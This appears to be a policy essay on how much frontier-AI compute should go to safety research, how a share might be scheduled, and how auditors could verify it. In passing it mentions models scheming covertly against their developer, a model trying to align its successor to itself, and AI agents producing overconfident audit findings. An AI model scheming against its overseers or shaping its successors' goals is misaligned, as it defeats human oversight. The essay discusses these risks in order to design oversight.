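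A developer that wants to delay also has a good excuse, because next month's model will be a better safety researcher than this month's. Pachocki comes close to this argument when he writes that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defensive systems, although he also wants confidence in safety to limit how fast companies scale. Kahn calls the argument circular. It may be right in a particular month, but a company could repeat it every month until the takeoff was over.

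A date or threshold fixed in advance would make the excuse harder to use. Suppose a company promised that a third of its agents' compute would go to safety once agents worked more hours than people. OpenAI would have reached that point this summer. This threshold is easy to measure but crude, since a company can change its agents' running time without changing what they achieve. Anthropic's automation index is more relevant because it measures how much of the research AI leads, but Anthropic compiles the index itself from Slack messages and other internal records.

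A company could instead tie the promise to a test of its AI agents' ability. The shadow evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues invented would suit this well, since outside researchers can keep supplying new unpublished questions. The promise would take effect once those researchers began to accept the agents' papers, because the agents would then be useful for open-ended safety research. By then, though, the same agents could also do open-ended capability research, and the takeoff might already have started. With a lower threshold, such as having better ideas than humans for fixing measurable faults, the promise would take effect much earlier, and Chen and colleagues' agents have arguably passed that threshold already.

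The company would have to prepare long before it reached any of these thresholds. It can reassign its agents in an afternoon, but it needs far longer to recruit experts who can judge the agents' work and to build benchmarks for faults that nobody has measured yet.

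## How large should the share be, and who gives up the compute?

The most quoted proposal is from 2024, when, as Gan notes, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This converts only roughly into compute, because "ethical use" covers more than safety research and budgets include salaries as well as chips. Anthropic puts about two thirds of its compute into research, so a third of its research compute would be about 22 percent of its total. That is between five and six times the share safety received there in the sampled July week.

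Nobody could have derived the one-third figure from evidence, because nobody knows how productive safety research is. It is a clear enough demand that safety research stop being a small item in the budget.

### The AI Futures Project's minimum shares

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains the most detailed proposal for dividing a company's compute. It would require every frontier developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The group wrote the paper in under a week and calls its proposals tentative.

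The 70 percent lets companies keep earning money from their existing models while leaving fewer chips for the next ones. The 25 percent is for research that needs a lot of compute, either for experiments or for monitoring AI systems as they run. A company could also donate this compute to outside non-profits. It would have to publish nearly everything it did with the safety compute, so that regulators would not have to separate safety work from capability work case by case.

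The group suggests starting well below 25 percent, with a minimum of about 5 percent, so that little would be lost if companies secretly spent all of it on capability research. The minimum would rise once the rules produced real safety work. The group wants companies and the government to try out a minimum of 5 to 20 percent now. The full version would apply at the latest when AI can fully automate software engineering. Group members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030.

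These percentages have different bases, so the table converts them, assuming that two thirds of a developer's compute goes to research.

| | Share for safety | Measured against | As a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week of July 2026 | 6% | research compute | 4% |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | at least 33% | research budgets | about 22% |
| AI Futures Project, trial period | 5 to 20% | all compute | 5 to 20% |
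| AI Futures Project, full version | at least 25% | all compute | at least 25% |

The rule in the last row of the table would change a company far more than the rule in the second, although the two rows look similar. The full version of the last rule would give safety five sixths of whatever compute remained for research, whereas a company could meet Bengio's demand and still use twice as much compute for capability as for safety. The AI Futures Project wants capability research to slow down, and the safety minimum is partly a way to use the chips this would free.

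### A model of the trade-off

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks who should give up the compute when a regulator divides one developer's chips among capability research, safety research and customers during a takeoff. The regulator wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. But it can reduce customers' service only so far, and it can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company.

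Without regulation, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Capability advances according to

pace = research productivity of the current model × (research share × total compute)^½

With an exponent of one half, each extra chip helps less than the last, and halving research compute cuts the pace to about 71 percent of what it was.

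Suppose the developer moves ten percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety, so the split becomes 40, 15 and 45. We can calculate the new length of the takeoff in four steps.

1. Total compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. The square root of four is two, so research capacity doubles every 12 months.
2. Capacity added up from the start to month *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1. At month 18 this is 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83, which is how much research the whole takeoff requires.
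3. With 40 percent of compute instead of 50, research capacity in every month is √(0.4/0.5), or 0.894, of what it would have been.
4. The takeoff now ends at the month *T* for which 0.894 × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 1.83. That gives 2^(*T*/12) = 3.04, and *T* is about 19.3 months.

Model productivity cancels out of the comparison because it depends only on the capability reached, and both versions of the company pass through the same capability levels. Cutting research compute by a fifth therefore delays the end by only 7 percent. If total compute did not grow, the delay would be 2.1 months instead of 1.3.

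Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns something by studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Tripling the share from 5 to 15 percent therefore speeds up learning by only 37 percent. At 5 percent, the danger from a model of given capability halves about every eight months.

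Danger also comes from two sources. Each month with a capable model in the world carries some risk, and so does each step up to a stronger one. On its own, going slower adds months of the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, but it also gives safety knowledge time to grow, which reduces both. In the example, this benefit easily outweighs the risk from the added months. Under the equations, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and about 53 percent after the ten-point move.

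### Customers or capability research?

Customers also lose from the ten-point move, because better models reach them later. Gan compares both ways of finding safety compute by how much service customers lose. The main results allow a loss of 11.5 percent of the value customers would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

Taking chips from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay new models. If research keeps 50 percent of compute, the allowed loss permits a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, leaving customers with 35.2 percent. From that point, Gan compares taking the next unit of safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from research removes 25 percent more danger because it also gives safety researchers more time, but it causes customers a 68 percent larger loss, so the chips should come from customers.

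Most of that extra loss comes from assuming that capability research stops at the end of the takeoff and the company reassigns the research chips to customers, whose share of compute jumps to 95 percent. Every month of delay postpones this increase. If customers can't use the extra chips and stay at 45 percent, taking a unit of compute from research hurts them slightly less than taking it from them directly, so capability research should give up compute too. This conclusion holds only if customers can use less than 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff.

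A company that had just built an AI better than its best researchers seems more likely to continue its research than to stop and rent out the chips, at least while it had rivals. Customers would then gain little from the company reaching that point sooner, which strengthens the case for taking safety compute from capability research.

Gan's other tests mostly point the same way, though sometimes only narrowly. If more than 64 percent of a developer's compute goes to capability research, slowing that research does little enough harm that extra safety compute should come from it, however much compute customers could use. If the share is below 42 percent, the safety compute should come from customers. Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that its extra safety compute should come from research, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying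 customers. However, that figure includes free users, and the estimated share for research and internal use, about two thirds, is only just above the 64 percent threshold. OpenAI's share was about half in 2025, between the two thresholds, so the right source for its safety compute depends on how much compute customers could use.

The choice also depends on how much customers value extra service. Estimates of how buyers respond to the price of AI output suggest that the value of each further unit falls quickly. If so, each chip taken from customers would cause a much larger loss, and the burden would fall firmly on research. These are short-run estimates, and Gan acknowledges that customers may respond more over longer periods. A regulator willing to impose a much larger loss on customers, above about 30 percent, should also turn to research, because by then customers would have few chips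 left to give up.

### Why safety compute should come early

The timing of the compute matters more than its source, at least while the allowed loss is small. Every row in this table leaves capability research at 50 percent. Full speed takes no compute from customers, and the other three rules take equal amounts from them.

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
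| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% for about the first 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | over a third at first, falling to 5% by about month 15 | 51.0% |

The two-stage rule uses slightly less chip-time than the constant share and removes considerably more danger. Knowledge gained in the first month protects against far more than knowledge gained in the last month, because it applies to everything that follows. Chips are also worth less to customers early on, when the models are weaker. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves the twelve-stage result by less than one point. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the same method reduces it to 14 percent.

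By this argument, promising to deliver most of the compute at the end is close to the worst possible arrangement. That would count against OpenAI's 2023 pledge, if it meant that most of the compute would come late, and against the Superalignment team's own plan to use most of its chips late.

The plan is less foolish than it appears in the model. Gan assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount, so 15 percent of the chips in month 1 produces as much learning as 15 percent of eight times as many chips in month 18. That is hard to believe for research done by AI agents, whose number grows with the chips. Gan also considers the case where the part of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of total compute. One reason for starting early then disappears, but starting early is still favoured because less danger is left to prevent as time passes. Safety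 research could also become more productive as models improve. In the main model, its productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff to justify raising its share of compute relative to customers' share. Automated researchers might well achieve that, since they can already outdo people at a fraction of the cost when they have a good benchmark.

A safety team also needs enough people to use an early burst of compute and review the results. A company that gave a third of its chips to an unprepared safety team in the first month would probably waste many of them.

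### What it costs to fix the share in advance

A company or regulator has to choose a share before it knows how well safety research works. To see how much this matters, Gan compares thirteen versions of the technology. They differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results transfer to stronger models, whether danger continues after the takeoff, and whether safety work also makes models more capable. For each version, Gan finds the best constant share and compares it with a single share chosen in advance to do reasonably well in all of them.

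In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, choosing the share in advance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 points over the best constant share for that version. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a pledge now, since ignorance about safety research is the usual reason for waiting. But this compares only constant shares. As the table above shows, any constant share raises the chance of catastrophe by more than six points compared with starting high and reducing the share over time.

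When safety work also makes models more capable, the gap grows to 5.9 points in the main case. The takeoff then slows less than the regulator expected and customers lose less, so the regulator should have asked for more safety compute. Since much alignment research has some effect on capability, these cases are at least as realistic as the other ten.

A share chosen in advance can do almost as well as one chosen knowing the technology and still leave a very high risk. If danger continues after the takeoff, it leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, and knowing the technology would barely have lowered that chance.

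### How far to trust the numbers

The fall in risk from 75 to 51 percent depends on two guesses by the AI Futures Project, so it is not a forecast. The group gave 75 percent as an illustrative judgement of the risk in a takeoff at full speed, and guessed that a regime of outside risk assessors could lower it to about 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates from it how productive safety research must be. The estimated benefit of the twelve-stage rule therefore depends on a guess about a different policy. If the pause had lowered the risk to 30 percent, the rule would have lowered it to 43 percent instead of 51. If the pause had lowered it only to 50 percent, the rule would have lowered it to 58.

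Changing these judgements changes the estimated risk a lot but hardly affects who should give up compute. Across the alternative versions of the danger, the customer share at which the answer changes stays between 62 and 65 percent. The conclusions about who gives up compute, and when, are therefore more robust than the probabilities, though they still depend on the assumptions about customers and learning.

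Gan, the preprint's only author, used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the result. The published equations reproduce both the 19.3 months and the 57.7 percent for a constant share, but this checks only the arithmetic. Gan leaves out some of the factors that matter most in practice, including rivals who respond, a company with its own aims, and investors who build fewer data centres when the rules tighten.

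### Buying time instead of chips

A developer can also help safety research by giving it more time. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models and use the time for safety. He thinks this would have been pointless in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of advanced AI. He calls the present ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

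He changed his mind because of the Hugging Face break-in and because AI has played a growing part in building its successors since the summer. He does not want to stop training, but proposes that companies slow down together so that none loses its position. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run AI companies more carefully, work on alignment and interpretability, and do more testing.

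In Gan's model, time and chips can partly replace each other. Raising safety's share from 5 to 25 percent for all 18 months produces about as much extra knowledge as 11 more months at 5 percent. That comparison favours time because Gan assumes half of all learning requires no safety compute. Even so, the comparison shows why a slowdown might do more good than a large pledge, particularly if safety research is short of ideas and reviewers rather than chips.

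Amodei's argument, however, depends on companies using the extra time for alignment, and he doesn't specify a share of compute that would make them do so. A developer could use a slower year to sell more of its existing models without expanding its safety team.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that a year or two is enough. He argues that getting the risk very low would take many years, which would require an agreement with China because the US lead is much shorter than that. He also estimates the effects of some of Amodei's later proposals, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve its successors. He estimates that applying this waiting period throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly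 all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. If it kept to that for the whole takeoff, Lifland expects the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work.

Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain. But if they are roughly right, the measures companies have been willing to take so far would gain weeks, while Amodei's argument is about years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

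### Is a fixed share the wrong tool?

The AI Futures Project criticises its own proposal because it would slow a company down at the wrong time. A constant cut to research compute causes most of the delay while the models are still fairly weak. Extra time is worth more near the end, when the danger is greater and the AI systems available to help with safety research are better.

Gan's equations show how large this effect could be. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so its minimums leave capability research with an effective 10 percent. The takeoff then lasts about 28 months instead of 18, but more than nine of the ten extra months fall in the first half of the climb in capability. The second half, which contains three quarters of the danger, takes 3.7 months instead of 2.9. On Gan's assumptions,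 the minimums would still bring the chance of catastrophe down to roughly a fifth, because safety researchers would have much more time to prepare. That is less reassuring if researchers can learn much about the strongest models only by working on them.

A second objection is that nobody can know what a share will achieve. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan compares rules that fix how a company divides its compute with a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. A fixed division makes development dates predictable, but the danger is higher if safety research turns out to be weak. A ceiling limits the danger, but weak safety research then delays development.

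A company may be unable to keep both the ceiling and a deadline. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if the company had no safety knowledge. Getting under the ceiling means halving the danger nearly six times, which would take about 17 months with every chip in safety research. The company has at most 30 months before a rival catches up. If safety research were half as productive as Gan estimates, the work would take more than 34 months, and the company would have to break its promise on either the ceiling or the deadline. A company that had promised a share of its compute could still keep its promise, but the public would be in much more danger than anyone had realised.

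Other proposals make the reallocation depend on events, as the IFP's thresholds would. The AI Futures Project once thought the ideal was a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors. Assessors could, for instance, demand that a company withdraw a model caught trying to align its successor to itself, which reserving compute, in any amount, would not achieve. The group recognised that assessors would have to be competent, that companies would pressure them, and that a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. It also worried that limits on near-term risk would do little to encourage long-term alignment research.

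Lifland writes that by December the group had switched to preferring caps on the compute used for AI research over blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities, though he thinks a pause and an international agreement would be better than either. One advantage of caps is that compute can be measured.

A cap on research compute would not by itself give safety research any compute. A company could comply by giving all the freed chips to paying customers, and in the current market it would have good reason to. The group's first proposal therefore set a minimum for safety as well as one for customers.

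## Could an outsider check that the share was delivered?

To check that a promised share was delivered, an outsider needs to know how much compute the company had, how much of it went to the work covered by the promise, and whether that work was safety research. Companies have to measure their total compute to pay for it. They have weaker reasons to record which team used it, and almost no reason to record what each job was for.

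### Counting the chips

An auditor could work out a company's total compute from purchase contracts, leases, cloud bills and data-centre inventories. Frontier developers rent much of their capacity, so their cloud providers also hold many of these records, and a developer can't quietly alter the providers' copies.

Outside estimates are too rough to replace these records. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100 chips. If OpenAI had given a safety team 300,000 of them, the team's share would have been 24 percent on the low estimate and 14 percent on the high one, so an outsider could not have told whether the company had kept a promise of 20 percent.

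Even with the records, an auditor would have to decide what belongs in the total. A company that has promised a percentage benefits from a smaller total, so it might leave out chips it has ordered but not received, or chips a partner runs on its behalf, as Microsoft does when it sells access to OpenAI's models. The auditor also needs a common unit for chips of different ages. H100 equivalents are the usual choice, but a conversion based only on arithmetic speed ignores memory and networking, which matter a great deal for large models.

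### Tracing chips to a team

In a large cluster, a program called a job scheduler assigns jobs to chips. It typically logs who submitted each job, the project, the number and type of chips, and the start and end times. Adding up the chip-hours of the jobs submitted by a team's members gives the team's total. Someone with such a log from OpenAI could check whether the Superalignment team had one to two percent of the company's compute, as its former members recalled.

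Usually only the developer holds this log. A cloud provider knows which customer is using a machine, but not which team. A developer could solve this by giving its safety team a separate cloud account. The provider's bill would then be an independent record of the team's compute, and a manager who borrowed the chips would leave a trace.

OpenAI may now have better internal records than it did in 2023. Its *Safety* news page lists a tool called Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026 as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". A company that can stop any job must know where it is running, but not necessarily its purpose.

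A company with a perfect log could still technically keep its promise while giving the safety team very little. Suppose it has 80,000 new chips and 20,000 old ones, and an old chip does a quarter of the work of a new one. If it promises a tenth of its chips to safety research and delivers 10,000 old ones, the team gets about 3% of the company's computing power.

| How an auditor counts | Safety's share |
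|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10% |
| Computing capacity, with an old chip counted as a quarter of a new one | 2.9% |
| Capacity the team can use, if other teams' jobs take priority half of the time | 1.5% |
| The same, without the third of it that goes to filters for a commercial product | 1.0% |

All four figures describe the same delivery. The scheduler's log would show the old chips, how long safety jobs waited, and how often other jobs interrupted them. The auditor could compare those waits with other teams' waits. Interruptions do little harm to a batch of small experiments that can run overnight, but they can ruin a training run that needs thousands of chips for three weeks.

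A quota can also encourage waste. A safety team that is 20 percent short of its target near the end of a quarter could meet it by running a large, pointless experiment. An auditor should therefore record both the compute the company offered and the compute the team used. If the team left some unused because it lacked ideas or reviewers, the company has not broken its promise.

### What the hardware can reveal

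Someone without access to a company's records might still learn something by monitoring its chips. Gan cites three studies of this approach. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than data or ideas because it is detectable and quantifiable. Shavit (2023) describes how chip monitoring could verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, and the developer would keep a record of the run. An inspector could then repeat parts of the run to check that the record matches the saved copies. Heim and colleagues (2024) look at cloud providers, which can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Training a large model keeps many chips busy for weeks while they constantly exchange data, whereas the load from a product's users rises and falls during the day.

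An inspector would not learn from any of this what a project is for. A job that trains a model to admit its mistakes looks much like a job that trains it to write better code. When interpretability researchers run a model to study its internal activity, the workload looks much like ordinary inference. Safety experiments can also be very small. The automated researchers in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment trained small models for about half an hour on one chip, and those runs are far smaller than the ones Shavit's scheme is meant to catch.

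Hardware monitoring therefore suits a limit on large training runs better than a minimum for safety research. A training run big enough to break the limit is hard to hide, but safety research looks like a company's other computing from the outside, so a shortfall is hard to detect.

### What counts as safety research?

Most of the dispute over a safety share would probably be about work with some claim to the name.

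| Work | Reason to count it | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | A model that ignores its instructions is hard to control | It makes the product better, so the company would do it anyway |
| Monitoring the company's own agents | It catches misbehaviour before it does harm | Its cost rises with capability research, and it may teach nobody how to align the next model |
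| Filtering harmful requests | It keeps help with weapons or hacking from users | The company needs the filters in order to sell the model |
| Interpretability | It might reveal a hidden goal | It can also help engineers find and fix faults in training |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | It shows when to hold a model back | The same tests tell the company how good its model is |

Training models to follow instructions is the hardest of these to classify, because it has served both safety and commercial goals. In 2022, OpenAI researchers described a method of training language models on human feedback as a step towards alignment. People preferred the trained model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Similar training later helped make ChatGPT a product that people would pay for. An auditor in 2022 could reasonably have counted the project as either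 safety research or product development.

Interpretability has a similar problem, because it can improve both safety and capabilities. Goodfire, an interpretability company, began working inside OpenAI in late 2026 to monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Stopping a model from deceiving its users makes it safer, but debugging a training run can also save a developer weeks of compute, which it could use to make its next model more capable.

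### Ways to separate safety from capability

The simplest method is to ask researchers what their projects are for. This takes little effort, and an honest answer is useful, but researchers know which answer their employer would like. Self-reports can be poor evidence even when people answer in good faith. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research, with access to non-public material. It found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One reason was a survey about how staff used the company's models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A survey that asked staff whether their work was safety research would have the same problems, which would weaken any pledge that depended on the answers.

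An auditor could instead look at what the research achieved. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues took dozens of language models and combined each model's scores on ordinary tests of ability into one capability score. They then measured how strongly results on well-known safety benchmarks correlated with this score. Many correlated strongly, so a developer could report progress on "safety" just by training a larger model. This suggests that a pledge should count a project only if it improves something that does not improve automatically with capability.

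The rule would exclude some obvious relabelling, but it is too crude to settle individual cases. It rates benchmarks rather than projects, and much good research never changes a benchmark score. Research into a fault too new to have a benchmark would score nothing. A method can also affect safety and capability at different times, as the 2022 work shows, so an auditor who classified it at publication might give a different answer from one who did so two years later.

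Another test is whether the company would have done the work without the promise. Economists apply the same test to subsidies and carbon offsets. If a product team had already planned and paid for a filter, moving it to the safety budget adds nothing to safety research. An auditor could check which group funded similar work before the pledge and count only the increase. This works well in the first year, but after three or four years nobody can say what the company would have done otherwise, especially if its models and the law have both changed.

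The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish nearly everything they do with their safety compute, which would avoid much of this argument. A company would gain little over its rivals by disguising capability research as safety research if those rivals could read the results. But it would also have to publish research on how to get around a model's safeguards, some of which should stay private. Gan's model treats the overlap between the two kinds of research as a feature of the technology rather than as cheating, which is surely right for much of the overlap.

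Since no test works alone, an auditor would do better to report mixed work separately than to classify every project as either safety or capability. Anthropic's 6 percent figure leaves mixed work out. If another 10 percent of its research compute had been mixed, a company with looser rules could have reported 16 percent for the same week. Reporting three numbers (safety only, mixed, and capability) would let a reader see how much the safety share depends on how mixed work is counted. A pledge could then specify in advance whether mixed work counts in full, by half or not at all.

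An auditor could draw 400 chip-hours at random from the scheduler's log and examine the job behind each one, since classifying every job would be impractical. Sampling by chip-hour rather than by job counts each job in proportion to the compute it used. If 6 percent of the sample were safety work, the true figure would probably lie between about 4 and 8 percent, which is easily enough to distinguish a company that gives 6 percent from one that gives 20. At half an hour per job, this would take one person about five weeks. If two reviewers disagreed about a tenth of the jobs, that would add more uncertainty than the sampling.

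The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a warning to auditors who might give the sorting to AI systems. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team said that agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. If agents did the first sort in a compute audit, people would have to check a random sample of their work.

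### The assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four groups of embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement followed Sam Altman's promise in September, made after Anthropic's, to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to the post, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes, it also supported OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord.

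| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers | Whether models work covertly against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
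| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce, a non-profit research group | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer study planned for 2027 |

Compute allocation is not among these subjects. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes more broadly that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though he is glad the assessments are happening and thinks the groups are well chosen. To check a compute pledge, an assessor would have to read budgets and scheduler logs, but the agreements are about models.

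Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. An outsider who tests a finished model cannot see those procedures. This case for embedding assessors applies quite directly to a pledge, because nobody could learn from a finished model how much compute the safety team had.

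Apollo's terms leave OpenAI considerable control over the assessment. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and may suggest others. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though Apollo can explain how a redaction affects that conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own limits an essential part of the pilot.

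For a compute pledge, the most important rule is the one about what staff tell the assessors. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. Almost everything the public knows about the Superalignment team's shortage came from conversations with employees. Under these terms, if a researcher told an assessor that the team had one percent of the compute, the assessor would need the allocation record or OpenAI's confirmation to publish the figure. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI when an employee is mistaken, but OpenAI also holds the record that would show whether the employee was right.

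Several outside researchers thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to more staff and can get official statements about things they learn informally.

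Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. He had been the technical contact for two of the break-in investigators. Korbak has a grievance, but his reading fits the agreements, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. His dismissal may also discourage other staff from talking to assessors. thezvi notes that OpenAI's stated reason for the firings involved sharing information with an outside safety collaborator.

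Transluce has the clearest procedure for disputes. It can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and received. Transluce first raises a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is now an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete report, while the public version will omit results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a compute audit used the same procedure, a safety team's complaint could reach directors without passing through the executives who had refused its requests.

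By early December one of the pilots was already in dispute. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Like the promise of compute, the promise of access had a clear headline, but the company decided afterwards what it meant.

### Anthropic and METR

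Anthropic made its arrangement with METR a month earlier and gave up more control. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, so these terms resulted partly from bargaining.

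Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. It compares the arrangement to the way bank supervisors work permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

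A review of Anthropic's practices could cover how the company divides its compute, so METR would be in a good position to check the 6 percent figure. But METR would have only the company's best-effort labels to check. For a reliable answer, Anthropic would need to record each job's purpose before running it. It could also give METR a random sample of jobs and let METR decide which were safety research.

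METR's independence has limits too. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Developers choose which evaluators to admit, and a group that lost access would lose much of its work. Transluce, which also takes no payment, relies on OpenAI for its pilot's compute. A compute audit would need less of this help from developers than a study of unreleased models, because the auditor would mostly read records, as accountants already do.

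### The 2023 pledge as a clause that someone could audit

OpenAI's promise of "20% of the compute we've secured to date" needed only a page or so of extra terms to be checkable. One version would read:

> For four years from 5 July 2023, OpenAI will offer the Superalignment team at least 22 million H100-hours of compute each quarter, which is a fifth of the compute OpenAI had running on that date. As chips on order at that date arrive, the amount will rise by a fifth of their compute. An outside auditor will hold the list of chips and orders. The team will receive the same mix of chips, access to models and priority as the group that trains OpenAI's next model. Only the team may postpone part of its compute to a later quarter. The compute is for research on aligning and controlling systems more capable than OpenAI's current models. Monitoring, misuse filters and work on products for release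 do not count, and work that serves both purposes counts as half. The team's leaders may lend compute to other groups for eligible work. If OpenAI closes the team, its members will choose a successor to hold the compute. Each quarter, OpenAI will publish the percentages of the promised compute that it offered and that the team used, and the number of requests it refused. The auditor will check these figures against the scheduler's log and a random sample of jobs. OpenAI will make up any shortfall, plus 25%, in the next quarter from the compute it had assigned to training new models.

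The 22 million figure is based on an estimate that OpenAI had about 50,000 H100 equivalents in July 2023. A fifth of that is 10,000 chips, which would provide just under 22 million chip-hours over the 2,184 hours in a 13-week quarter. This is the most generous reading of the pledge. OpenAI could have promised less at first and more later, and an auditor could have checked that just as easily. The public reports would contain only percentages and a count of refusals, so the company would not have had to reveal its total compute to rivals.

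| Term | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Unit and base | That OpenAI had promised a fixed amount, although many people heard a share of its growing total |
| Quarterly minimum | The shortfall itself, and the fact that nobody had told the team how much it would get each year |
| Chip quality and priority | Whether the team's chips really were on "the oldest cluster", as one researcher said |
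| Eligible work | Any attempt to count product work by other teams |
| Who may draw on it | That the compute had no owner after OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 |
| Reporting | The executives' repeated refusals of requests for extra compute |
| Remedy | Whether OpenAI was willing to give up any capability research to keep its word |

If the New Yorker's sources are right and the team's share was the same from the start, the team had 500 to 1,000 of OpenAI's 50,000 chips in July 2023 (one to two percent), or 1.1 to 2.2 million H100-hours a quarter. The first report, due in October 2023, would have shown that OpenAI had delivered about a twentieth to a tenth of what it owed. Sutskever was still on the board then, and the team had lost only three months.

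Of these terms, the definition of eligible work would cause the most arguments, but it would have made little difference at OpenAI, where the reported problem was that the chips never arrived. The quarterly minimum and the count of refusals would have revealed that without anyone having to decide what counts as safety research. An executive who thought the commitment unrealistic, as Murati reportedly did, would have had to say so while the company was drafting the clause, before researchers joined or stayed because of it.

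## Can a company bind itself to a safety share?

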